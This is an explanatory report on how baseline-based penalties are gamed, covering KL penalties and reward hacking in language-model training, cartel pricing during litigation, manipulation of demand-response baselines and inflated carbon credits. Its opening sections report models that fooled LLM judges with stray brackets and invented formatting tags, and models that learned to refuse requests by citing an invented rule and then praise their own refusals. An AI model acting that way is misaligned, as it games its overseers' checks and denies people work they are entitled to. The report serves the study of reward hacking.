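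Tests from 2026 had conflicting results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large language model as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model against one of these smaller judges, a 14-billion-parameter model that gave scores without first reasoning in writing. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the model hacked the judge and its score from the gold-standard judge fell.

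This sweep covered one judge and one starting model, and a weight above 0.1 might have worked. The gold-standard judge also made mistakes. In other runs without a KL penalty, models learned to refuse requests, claim that the requests broke an invented rule, and praise their own refusals, and the gold-standard judge scored these responses highly.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a KL penalty could help a great deal. They trained small models on school mathematics problems and checked the answers with either a fixed rule or a language model. The problems have known answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy.

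| Checker | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the language-model judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The reference policy would rarely produce such text, which may be why the KL penalty worked well here. A subtler way of fooling a judge might require much less divergence from the reference policy.

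Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, and so does Liu and colleagues' formula. Neither study therefore tested the version that performed best for Shah and colleagues, which puts the log ratio in the reward.

### Measuring where the agent ends up

An agent that takes many actions can stay close to the reference at each step and still end up with very different outcomes. Suppose the reference has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and the agent has a 1 per cent chance. The divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the reference has a 10 per cent chance of having made the mistake and the agent has a 63 per cent chance.

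*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The controller learns to give slightly smaller doses than its reference policy, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes comparing the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

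Their argument starts from why designers accept an imperfect reward. In situations that the reference policy usually encounters, the imperfect reward tends to rise and fall with the true one. Let ρ be the correlation between them in those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The true and measured gains are improvements over the reference, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of the agent's frequency to the reference's for each state and action, averaged over what the agent does, minus one. If ρ is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1, a χ² of 2.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the agent may have become worse than the reference.

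Chi-squared divergence also penalizes visits to states the reference rarely reaches more heavily than KL does. If the agent visits a state a thousand times as often as the reference does, that state contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared average but only 6.9, the natural log of 1,000, to the KL average.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the measures in four simulations where an agent could exploit a flawed reward. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars could raise the average speed by blocking motorway on-ramps. The table shows true reward, and higher numbers are better.

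| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

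All three penalties prevented severe hacking, but the action penalty barely changed performance in the pandemic and glucose simulations. These results use the penalty weight for each method that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly in tasks this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. The penalty therefore also depends on that network's accuracy. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole reply counts as one action, so the two kinds of distance are the same. They differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

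A poor reference limits what any of these penalties can achieve. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, but the best result with any penalty was −10.24, much closer to the reference's −12.26. A penalty weight large enough to prevent reward hacking also kept the agent from finding much better policies.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that KL penalties can produce good policies when the reference performs well enough. For other cases, they use the reference only for comparison. People choose between its behaviour and the trained agent's, and a program learns from those choices how to correct the reward. The agent can then move far from a poor reference.

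### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers drop the penalty, especially when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 did this in 2025, while the Kimi K2 team kept the penalty to stabilise training. A rule that compares an answer with the correct one is harder to exploit than a learned reward, so the penalty is less necessary. The penalty also slows learning and, as explained earlier, keeps rare solutions rare. Shah and colleagues found that larger penalty weights gave worse results in mathematics, and in the experiment with the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

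The penalty can still be useful when training runs on many machines at once, because the model then learns from responses that older versions of it wrote. Shah and colleagues found that either of the two stable versions of the penalty could steady training of this kind that was unstable without a penalty.

Training against a fixed rule can also cause milder problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model without a penalty on harder mathematics problems, its accuracy on the most difficult group rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent.

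Their alternative, gradient regularisation, needs no reference policy. It penalises the model when a small change in its parameters would change the expected reward sharply. The idea is that hacking often relies on a narrow error in the reward, such as a high score for one odd arrangement of brackets, and a slightly different model would lose that score. In the earlier test with the language-model judge, this method raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the KL penalty. It might not help if the reward is wrong about a broad range of responses, because small changes to the model wouldn't affect the score much.

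Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also train without an explicit KL penalty. They argue that keeping a model near its reference suppresses useful improvements, and they instead adjust the reward to allow for errors it may contain. Their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

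### Resetting the reference

Developers can also keep the penalty but replace the reference during training. In a reference reset, a copy of the current model becomes the new reference. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the model can move away again.

If each round of training reaches its best policy, k rounds with weight β lead to the same policy as one round with weight β/k and the original reference. In the refund example with β at 0.5, the model grants 45 per cent of requests after one round, 86 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

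Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on models that summarised Reddit posts, usually resetting every 200 training steps. The table shows how often a gold-standard reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
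| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

To check whether resets merely weakened the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues also trained the smaller Pythia model with its original reference and a penalty weight of β in the first round, β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on. In theory, this gives the same best policy as resetting after each round. The declining weight did better than a constant one, but not as well as resets. They suggest that each reset keeps the model near the good responses it has just found, whereas a lighter penalty lets it move away from them. They also found that the reward model became more accurate on the model's own responses late in each round.

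Resetting the reference didn't consistently help in another test, which measured how well models followed general instructions. Compared with keeping the reference fixed, resets did slightly better for the smallest of three models, slightly worse for the middle one, and 3.6 percentage points worse for the largest.

Resetting the reference is risky because the penalty then ignores all earlier drift, including any the developers would have wanted to prevent. In the earlier example, training with an accurate reference raised the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to 0.3 per cent. If the developer then resets the reference and trains for another round, the model gives that response 90 per cent of the time. The model's divergence is 4.9 nats from the new reference but 12.1 nats from the original. This happens even if the model does not try to influence the reset; a later section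 considers agents that plan around a moving baseline. Developers who use resets can keep the original reference and continue measuring the total distance from it.

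## How firms, electricity users and carbon projects have moved their own baselines

Developers move the baseline themselves when they reset a language model's reference policy. Firms and customers have also moved baselines by changing what they charge or consume while someone was collecting data for the estimate.

### Pricing during a damages claim

Courts often estimate a cartel's but-for price from the prices its members charged after the cartel ended, partly because its end is usually easier to date than its beginning. But the members may set those prices before they know what they owe. Harrington (2004), in *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation*, works out what they would charge in that situation.

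In the model, an authority has caught n firms that sell similar products, and a court has yet to calculate damages. The court's estimate is a weighted average of earlier and later prices:

but-for price = w · p̄ + (1 − w) · p₀

Here p̄ is the firms' average price since the cartel ended, p₀ is the competitive price from before it began, and w is the weight on the later price. Each firm sets its own price to maximise

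current profit − λ · q · (cartel price − but-for price)

where q is the quantity the firm sold in each period of the cartel. The penalty weight λ combines the damages multiple with the length of the cartel relative to the litigation. If the cartel lasted six times as long as the litigation and the court awards single damages, λ is 6.

Suppose first that w is fixed. If one firm adds a dollar to its price, the average p̄ rises by 1/n of a dollar and the estimated but-for price rises by w/n. The firm's damages fall by λwq/n. It therefore keeps raising its price until the profit it would lose on a further small increase equals that saving:

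marginal profit + λwq/n = 0

Without a damages claim, the firm would stop at the competitive price, where marginal profit is zero. The claim makes it go further.

Harrington also lets w fall as the later price rises, reaching zero at the cartel price, because a court is unlikely to accept prices that high as competitive. The condition becomes

marginal profit + (λq/n) · [w + w′ · (p̄ − p₀)] = 0

where w′, the rate at which the weight changes as the price rises, is negative. The firms then charge more than the competitive price but less than the cartel price. The upper limit depends on this assumption about the court. With a fixed weight, a few of Harrington's numerical cases would have put the price during litigation above the cartel price, and the published results leave those out.

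The table gives some of the results for fairly similar products that cost 10 to make, with a fixed weight and λw equal to 3.

| Number of firms | Competitive price | Cartel price | Price during litigation | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.18 | 40.62 | 26.28 | 45% |
| 4 | 13.10 | 25.68 | 15.03 | 15% |
| 8 | 11.38 | 17.87 | 11.86 | 4% |

The effect is larger in concentrated industries because a firm with few rivals sold more during the cartel, so it owes damages on more units, and because its price has more influence on the average. A longer cartel also strengthens the effect by increasing λ. If λw is 6 instead of 3, two firms charge 34.38, 89 per cent above the competitive price.

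Harrington describes the 45 per cent as the error in the estimated but-for price, which is correct only if the court ignores the earlier prices. If the court weights both periods equally, its estimated but-for price is 22.23, which is 22 per cent too high, and its estimated overcharge is 18 per cent too low.

This needn't reduce the firms' current profits. Each would earn more by cutting its price alone, but when both firms in the first row keep their prices up, each earns about 63 per period instead of 35. The damages claim therefore helps them sustain higher prices without an agreement, and their customers overpay a second time.

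### Graphite electrodes and gasoline

Harrington suggests that this may have happened with graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap. The cartel ran from about July 1992 to June 1997, and its members had 94 per cent of the market when it began. The price was $1.00 a pound beforehand and peaked at $1.56. One producer's annual reports give an average of $1.42 for 1997 and $1.37 for 1998. Two years after the cartel ended, the price was $1.21. A court that used $1.21 instead of $1.00 as the but-for price would estimate the peak overcharge at 35 cents a pound rather than 56.

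Costs don't seem to explain the difference. Wages had risen by about a quarter by the end of 1999, but electricity prices had hardly changed, and petroleum coke, a major raw material, had become much cheaper. Harrington couldn't find prices for coal tar pitch, the other main material.

The gradual decline fits the theory, since firms have less reason to keep prices high as they settle more claims. But Harrington says the case can't test the theory, because there is no public record of when the private claims were settled. More than 30 steelmakers sued, and almost all of them settled out of court. Harrington does give dates for one producer's settlements with public authorities, which took place in 1998 in the United States, 1999 in Canada and 2001 in the European Union. These dates are weak evidence, and the private claims matter more, because public fines depend mainly on a cartel's sales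 and give firms little reason to raise later prices.

Tacit collusion could also have kept prices high. Chowdhury and Crede's students kept their prices up after a cartel even though they had no damages to reduce. Or the price before the cartel may have been unusually low. In the 18 months before the citric acid cartel began, the price fell from about 80 cents a pound to 60, and the cartel then brought it back to 80. If firms tend to form cartels during price wars, prices from before the cartel make a poor baseline too.

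Harrington argues that these other explanations predict permanently high prices, whereas litigation would keep them high only until the claims end. But tacit collusion can also break down gradually, as it did in the experiment. A better test is whether prices fall when firms settle a claim, after allowing for changes in cost and demand.

*Testing post-cartel pricing during litigation* (Erutku, 2012) tested the theory on a retail gasoline cartel in Quebec and found "some support" for its predictions. This makes it more plausible that firms raise prices to reduce damages, but we can't tell from one market how common the practice is or how much it distorts awards.

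### Paying customers to use less electricity

In electricity markets, there is more direct evidence of people moving baselines, because meters record what customers do hour by hour. Grid operators pay some customers to use less power when it is scarce, which is called demand response. A meter can't show how much a customer would have used otherwise, so the operator estimates a baseline and pays

price × (baseline − metered use)

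The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale power markets, gives a simple example in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). If a customer has a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) and draws 16 MW, the grid operator pays it for a reduction of 3 MW.

This scheme pays electricity customers for using less than a baseline instead of charging them for using more, but it works like a penalty because each unit a customer uses reduces its payment by the price of that unit. As with other penalties that simply subtract a baseline, a fixed error in the baseline doesn't change how much power the customer saves. But if the customer can raise the baseline, each megawatt it adds earns it the price of a megawatt-hour for every hour the operator pays for.

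In 2007, the operator of New England's grid ran a programme in which participants could easily raise their baselines and keep them high. For each hour between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., the operator set a new participant's initial baseline at the average power it drew from the grid in that hour over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline with each new day's use, but left out weekends, holidays and days when it had accepted the participant's offer to cut back.

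The rule left those days out because a customer that had cut its use on request would otherwise have lowered its own baseline and earned less for the next cut. But it also let a customer keep its first baseline indefinitely if the operator accepted its offers every day. The minimum offer was $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted almost every offer at the minimum.

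### Two paper mills

Two paper mills in Maine, Lincoln and Rumford, used these rules to collect payments for reductions they never made. Both had their own generators. The operator's baseline counted only power from the grid, so a mill could raise its baseline by turning its generator down and buying the difference, without making any more paper.

According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the Lincoln mill cut its generator's output by about 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five measured days, and its use of grid power rose from 16 MW to 19 MW. Its grid use returned to 16 MW at 6 p.m. After those five days, the mill ran its generator normally during the day, so its ordinary grid use looked like a saving of 3 MW.

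FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for the Rumford mill describes the same method on a larger scale.

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's usual electricity use | 20 MW | 95 MW |
| Cut in generator output while the operator measured the baseline | 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of buying replacement power | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Total payments, July 2007 to February 2008 | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
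| Mill's share of the payments | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |

Companies that enrolled or referred the mills kept the rest of the money, and electricity customers across New England bore the cost.

Rumford's plan came from an energy consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, and its managing member, Richard Silkman. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) for the consultancy, Silkman told the mill it could earn back the $120,000 within a week. The programme paid $36,193 for the first day, and about 85 per cent of that was the mill's share, so four days at that rate would have covered the cost. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy assured them it was.

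Lincoln's baseline fell a little, from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, because the operator didn't accept the mill's offers on seven days. On five of those, the mill had missed the deadline. In July and August 2007, the mill had checked that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. FERC treated this as evidence that the mill intended to keep the baseline high.

Lincoln and the consultancy argued that the rules were unclear and that nobody had told them how to run a generator during the measurement. FERC replied that a participant only had to run its plant as usual, and that conduct can be fraud without breaking a specific rule.

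Lincoln also argued that its generator was already reducing demand on the grid, so turning it down during the measurement showed what the mill would use without any demand response. FERC rejected this because the programme paid for reductions from normal use, which included running the generator. A baseline without the generator might have made sense if the programme had aimed to reward all generation on customers' sites. Lincoln replied that the old generator was too unreliable to count on, but the mill had turned it down only during the hours that set the baseline, even though buying the power cost more than generating it.

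The consultancy's strongest point was that Rumford's purchases from the grid varied so much that nobody could say what was normal. That variation does make the right baseline hard to estimate, but it doesn't explain why the mill spent $120,000 on power it could have generated more cheaply.

The grid operator noticed the pattern and proposed a new minimum offer in February 2008. The minimum rose from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, so the operator would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. Lincoln's last accepted offer was on 7 February.

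The penalties took much longer. In 2013, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2,836,419 it had received, but it was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3,036,419 for both. In practice, the penalty was only $200,000. FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return the $379,016 it had received. Lincoln refused, and went bankrupt while the case was in court. A 2016 settlement turned both sums into claims on whatever remained after Lincoln's liquidation, and FERC didn't know how much it would receive.

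FERC had ordered the consultancy to pay a $7.5 million penalty. According to FERC's list of civil penalty actions, the consultancy settled in November 2020 for a penalty of $708,159 and the return of $166,841, and Silkman settled for $600,000. Both mills accepted the facts in their agreements but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

### Stadium lights

Some programmes estimate the baseline from a customer's use on the same day, just before or after the operator asks for a cut. This can be more accurate than using earlier days, because the weather is the same, but it lets a customer raise its baseline once it learns that a cut is coming.

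FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise describes a case at Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' baseball park. Enerwise enrolled large customers in a programme run by PJM, the grid operator for Maryland and several other states, and the customers promised to cut their electricity use during emergencies. On 24 September 2010, PJM declared an emergency that would start in two hours. Witnesses saw the stadium lights come on, although there was no game that day.

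Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before an event. That August, they switched on lights and air-handling equipment before a test, then shut them down 15 minutes before it began. They did the same before three emergencies in 2010. This made the savings look larger than they were, and the grid had to supply more power just before an emergency.

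The extra load earned no money in 2009 because Enerwise's customers around Baltimore would together have passed that year's test without it. It earned none in 2010 either, because PJM noticed the unusual use before paying and estimated the baseline another way. The stadium still met its commitment under the new estimate.

Enerwise agreed to a $780,000 penalty in 2013, without admitting or denying a violation. The penalty covered the lights and also Enerwise's promise of savings from two backup generators at the stadium, which it knew couldn't reliably run together. Enerwise also returned $20,726 that related only to the generators. The case shows that a customer moved its baseline on instruction, but not that anybody profited from it.

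### When customers pay for falling short

A penalty for missing a target can also encourage customers to move their baselines. Under PJM's testing rules in 2009, a company that delivered too little across an area lost 120 per cent of the revenue for the missing amount, so even a company that expected no extra payment had a reason to make its savings look bigger.

Suppose a customer has promised to cut 10 MW and pays $300 for each megawatt it falls short. It can make a real cut of x megawatts at a cost of 50x² dollars, or raise its baseline by y megawatts at a cost of 100y² dollars. The operator sees only the total, x + y, so another megawatt of either saves the customer $300. The customer does best by increasing each until its marginal cost, 100x or 200y, reaches $300, which gives a real cut of 3 MW and a false cut of 1.5 MW from the raised baseline.

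| Penalty per MW short | Real cut | False cut | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3 MW | 1.5 MW | 4.5 MW |
| $600 | 6 MW | 3 MW | 9 MW |
| $900 | 6.7 MW | 3.3 MW | 10 MW |

A third of the measured cut is false at every penalty. Raising the penalty increases the real savings until it reaches about $667, when the customer appears to keep its promise in full. Raising it further has no effect. To get a real cut of 10 MW, the operator would have to make it harder or more expensive to raise the baseline.

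### Evidence from 71 electricity customers

The mill and stadium cases were discovered because somebody noticed odd behaviour. In *Money for Nothing?*, Chen and Kleit (2016) looked for signs of manipulation among 71 customers near Philadelphia, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, that took part in another PJM programme between January 2010 and August 2011.

PJM set a customer's weekday baseline for each hour by averaging its use on the four highest-use days among its five most recent weekdays without an accepted offer. A customer could raise its baseline by using more power on those days, or by choosing when to make offers, without changing its use.

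Chen and Kleit give the example of a shipyard that uses 100 megawatts on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 on the other weekdays, when it assembles ships. If it offers to cut its use only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes entirely from Mondays and Tuesdays. PJM then pays it for a 40-megawatt reduction, though it is following its usual schedule.

They found that baselines rose by an average of 15 per cent over the period, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1 to 2 per cent. This gap alone isn't good evidence of manipulation, because many small customers left the programme during the first winter, which would raise the average even if nobody's baseline changed.

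Comparing each customer with itself over time avoids that problem. A customer's baseline was about 0.9 MW higher, or roughly 8 per cent of the average baseline, for every 1,000 additional hours it had taken part. A simpler comparison between customers gave a figure ten times as large, presumably because bigger customers tended to take part for longer. The smaller figure is more believable and still statistically significant, but it could include real growth in a customer's electricity use.

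Chen and Kleit also studied when customers made offers. On a mild day after a hot spell, electricity prices are low, so customers earn little for a real cut. But the baseline still reflects the air conditioning they used on the hot days, so they can appear to save power without doing anything. New participants were less likely to make offers on such days, but they became more likely to as they gained experience, as we would expect if they were learning how the baseline worked.

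How quickly participants learned is less clear. Chen and Kleit report, based on one of their statistical models, that a high baseline on a mild day began to attract offers after about 500 hours of experience, or 40 days of taking part. The coefficients in their other models imply that this took only 12 to 15 hours, or about one day.

The data covered only the hours in which customers took part, so Chen and Kleit couldn't see whether anyone had used extra power on the days that set the baseline. They inferred manipulation from the pattern of offers. Some customers may have made no offers during the hot spell because they needed their air conditioning, then noticed that offers on the mild day would pay well, which would be exploiting a baseline error. The same pattern would appear if customers had held back during the hot spell to keep those days in the calculation, which would be moving the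 baseline.

Regulators may treat a claim for savings as manipulation even if nobody has inflated a meter reading. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that hadn't reduced energy use.

### Waste gas in Russia

Carbon credits use the same subtraction as demand response. A project earns credits for its baseline emissions minus its actual emissions, and a buyer can use those credits to offset its own emissions. If the baseline is too high, some of the credits represent reductions that didn't happen, so the buyer's emissions are not fully offset.

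Some chemical plants produce HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride as waste. Both gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a plant can earn many credits by destroying a small amount. The baseline is the amount of gas the plant would otherwise have released. If the scheme assumes the plant would have released all the waste gas it produces, the plant can earn more credits by producing more gas and destroying it.

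Suppose a plant normally produces 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and earns 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroys, the rate under the Kyoto Protocol. It earns 1.17 million credits by destroying all 100 tonnes. If it deliberately produces 150 tonnes and destroys them all, it earns 1.755 million. It emits no HFC-23 in either case, but it can sell an extra 585,000 credits that don't represent any reduction in emissions, and each one lets a buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide.

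Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6 under one of the Kyoto Protocol's crediting schemes increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase.

Every project reached record levels of waste gas just when the extra gas became valuable, which is strong evidence that the plants moved their baselines. Higher demand for their products might also have produced more waste, but the timing would then be a surprising coincidence. The plants also had a clear motive, because credits for destroying these gases can be worth far more than the cost of destroying them.

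### Forest credits

Forest projects have also received too many credits because their baselines were wrong, but it is harder to tell whether anyone moved those baselines. In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley and colleagues (2022) examined a scheme that compares the carbon in a project's forest with a regional average. They estimated that 29.4 per cent of the credits they analysed, or 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, didn't represent real savings. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 20.1 to 37.8 per cent.

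Selection can explain this even if nobody manipulated the average. Suppose the trees in half of a region naturally store 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare and those in the other half store 50, so the average is 100. An owner in the first half can enrol and receive credit for 50 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, while an owner in the second half has no reason to enrol. The average is correct for the region but too low for the forests that join. The owners who enrol are exploiting a baseline error, as the hospital did when it treated the patients whose baselines were too low.

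In other schemes, the baseline is a forecast of how much forest would disappear without the project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared each of 26 such projects in six countries with a combination of similar places that had no project, weighted to match the project area's earlier history. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough information, about 6 per cent of the 89 million credits expected by 2020 corresponded to real reductions.

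The comparison places are also an estimate of what would have happened, so the exact share could be wrong. But the errors would have to be very large, and mostly in one direction, to explain such a gap.

An honest forecast can fail in this way if a new law or lower crop prices slow deforestation across a whole country. A developer can also inflate the forecast by basing it on a nearby area where people are clearing the forest unusually fast. Developers often propose their own baselines, which gives them the opportunity to do this. A later section considers how to make self-reported baselines more reliable. An investigator can't tell from the number of excess credits whether a forecast was honest or inflated. To find out, they would need to know which other areas the developer could have chosen and why it rejected them.

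## Whether learning agents move their own baselines

A developer can test whether an agent moves its own baseline by repeating the training with the baseline fixed in advance, so that nothing the agent does affects it. If the agent then learns different behaviour, it had been moving its baseline, and if it learns the same behaviour, it was at most exploiting an error that was already there, like the teacher that fell silent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a comparison of this kind to define when a recommender system has learned to manipulate its users. An investigator who suspects that a forest project inflated its forecast can't run such a test, because the project can't be repeated.

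An agent can learn to shift a baseline because doing so pays only if it meets three requirements:

- its actions must affect the data that the estimator uses;
- its training must reward effects that arrive later, since a baseline usually moves after the agent has acted;
- it must come across the move while exploring.

A consultant explained to the Rumford paper mill how to move its baseline, but a learning agent usually has to discover this by trial and error.

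### A baseline that averages past prices

Take the earlier seller, whose units cost 20 to make and whose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. Suppose the regulator's baseline is a rolling average of the seller's own prices, which absorbs a share α of each new price:

next baseline = (1 − α) · baseline + α · price

The penalty is λ(price − baseline), so it becomes a refund when the seller's price is below the baseline. The seller gives each round γ times the weight of the round before.

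If the seller raises its price by 1 for a single round, it immediately pays λ more. The baseline is then higher by α in the next round, by α(1 − α) in the round after that, and so on. Each of these increases reduces a later penalty, and together they are worth

λ · (γα + γ²α(1 − α) + γ³α(1 − α)² + …) = λ · γα/(1 − γ + γα)

Subtracting this from λ leaves the penalty that the seller effectively faces:

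λ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γα)

That is about a third of λ when γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1, and all of λ when γ is 0. The table gives the seller's best price when λ is 60. Without a penalty, the seller would charge 60.

| Weight on the next round, γ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.3 | 32.7 | 40.0 |
| 0.95 | 34.8 | 49.7 | 57.1 |
| 0.99 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 59.4 |

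A patient seller almost ignores the penalty if the baseline catches up quickly. The regulator wouldn't see this in its records, because the baseline eventually reaches whatever price the seller holds, and the measured excess falls to zero.

Economists have studied a related problem with production targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose good results today lead to more ambitious targets later. This gives the enterprise a reason to hold back, whereas the seller has a reason to charge more, but in both cases the update weakens today's incentive.

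This is harder for a program to learn than for us to calculate. With γ at 0.95 and α at 0.1, a seller that raises its price by 1 for one round immediately loses 60 in penalty, then recovers 6, 5.4 and 4.9 over the next three rounds. Random changes in demand could easily hide amounts this small. A Q-learning agent whose table leaves out both the baseline and its own past prices also has no direct way to credit a later saving to the price that produced it.

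The learning rule matters too. Arslan and colleagues, who also set γ to 0.95, first trained a small language model to set prices by policy gradient alone, and it never reached a collusive outcome. Policy gradient also failed with a simple table that included the relevant information, while Q-learning succeeded with the same table. The competitive benchmark in their market was fixed, so no agent could move it. But the result suggests that two agents with the same incentive and information may differ in whether they find a strategy that benefits them only after several rounds.

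### When training ignores the future

Setting the discount factor γ to zero seems to remove the incentive to move a baseline, but another part of the training process can bring it back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. In the second, an agent with γ at 0 plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next.

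Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods did not pursue the later benefit in either test. This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on its present performance, but the selection step favoured learners that had made their own later rounds easier, and failures became common. Q-learning sometimes failed as well, even when only immediate reward counted.

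The pricing example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer runs many copies of the seller with γ at 0, α at 0.1 and a baseline that starts at 20, and keeps those that earn the most, net of penalties, over 50 rounds. A copy that happens to hold a high price incurs large penalties in the first few rounds, but very small ones once the baseline has caught up. Among copies that each hold one price throughout, the one that earns the most charges about 54, although a seller with γ at 0 would choose to charge 30.

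Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices could change users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation included drift by design, so the result shows that the outer selection step increased it. In the two small tests, rotating learners among copies of the environment prevented the problem, because a learner no longer stayed to benefit from a shift it had caused. Rotation did not work well with the simulated recommender.

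### Bidders that lower their own reserve price

The closest example with trained agents comes from online advertising auctions. In one common design, the highest bidder wins if its bid is at least its personal reserve price, and pays the larger of that reserve and the second-highest bid. The seller estimates the reserve from the bidder's past bids, and a high reserve costs the bidder money, although a reserve price isn't the zero point of a penalty.

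Suppose a bidder's valuations of the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller chooses the reserve r that maximises r times the share of bids at or above r. If the bidder always bids its true valuation, that reserve is 0.5.

*Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) describes a better strategy for the bidder, which is to bid honestly on items worth more than 0.5 to it and overbid on items worth less. In this example, it bids 0.25/(1 − v) for an item worth v below 0.5, so an item worth 0.2 gets a bid of about 0.31. The seller then expects the same revenue from every reserve between 0.25 and 0.5, and even a slight preference for selling more items would lead it to choose 0.25. The bidder overpays for some low-value items in exchange for this lower reserve. Against one honest rival, its average payment stays at 0.208 per auction, but its average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.132 because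 it wins more often.

In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) trained a neural network to find such strategies. A bidder that considers only the current auction does best by bidding honestly, but the network, which was trained on long-run gains, did much better than honest bidding in several types of auction.

An earlier attempt without a neural network got stuck because a tiny change in the bids could make the reserve price jump. In one case the bidder's cut-off for winning rose from 0.18 to 0.58, and its average gain fell from 0.14 to 0.09. Nedelec and colleagues solved this by training on a smoother version of the problem. They also built the seller's rule into the training objective, so the network didn't have to discover that its bids affected the reserve.

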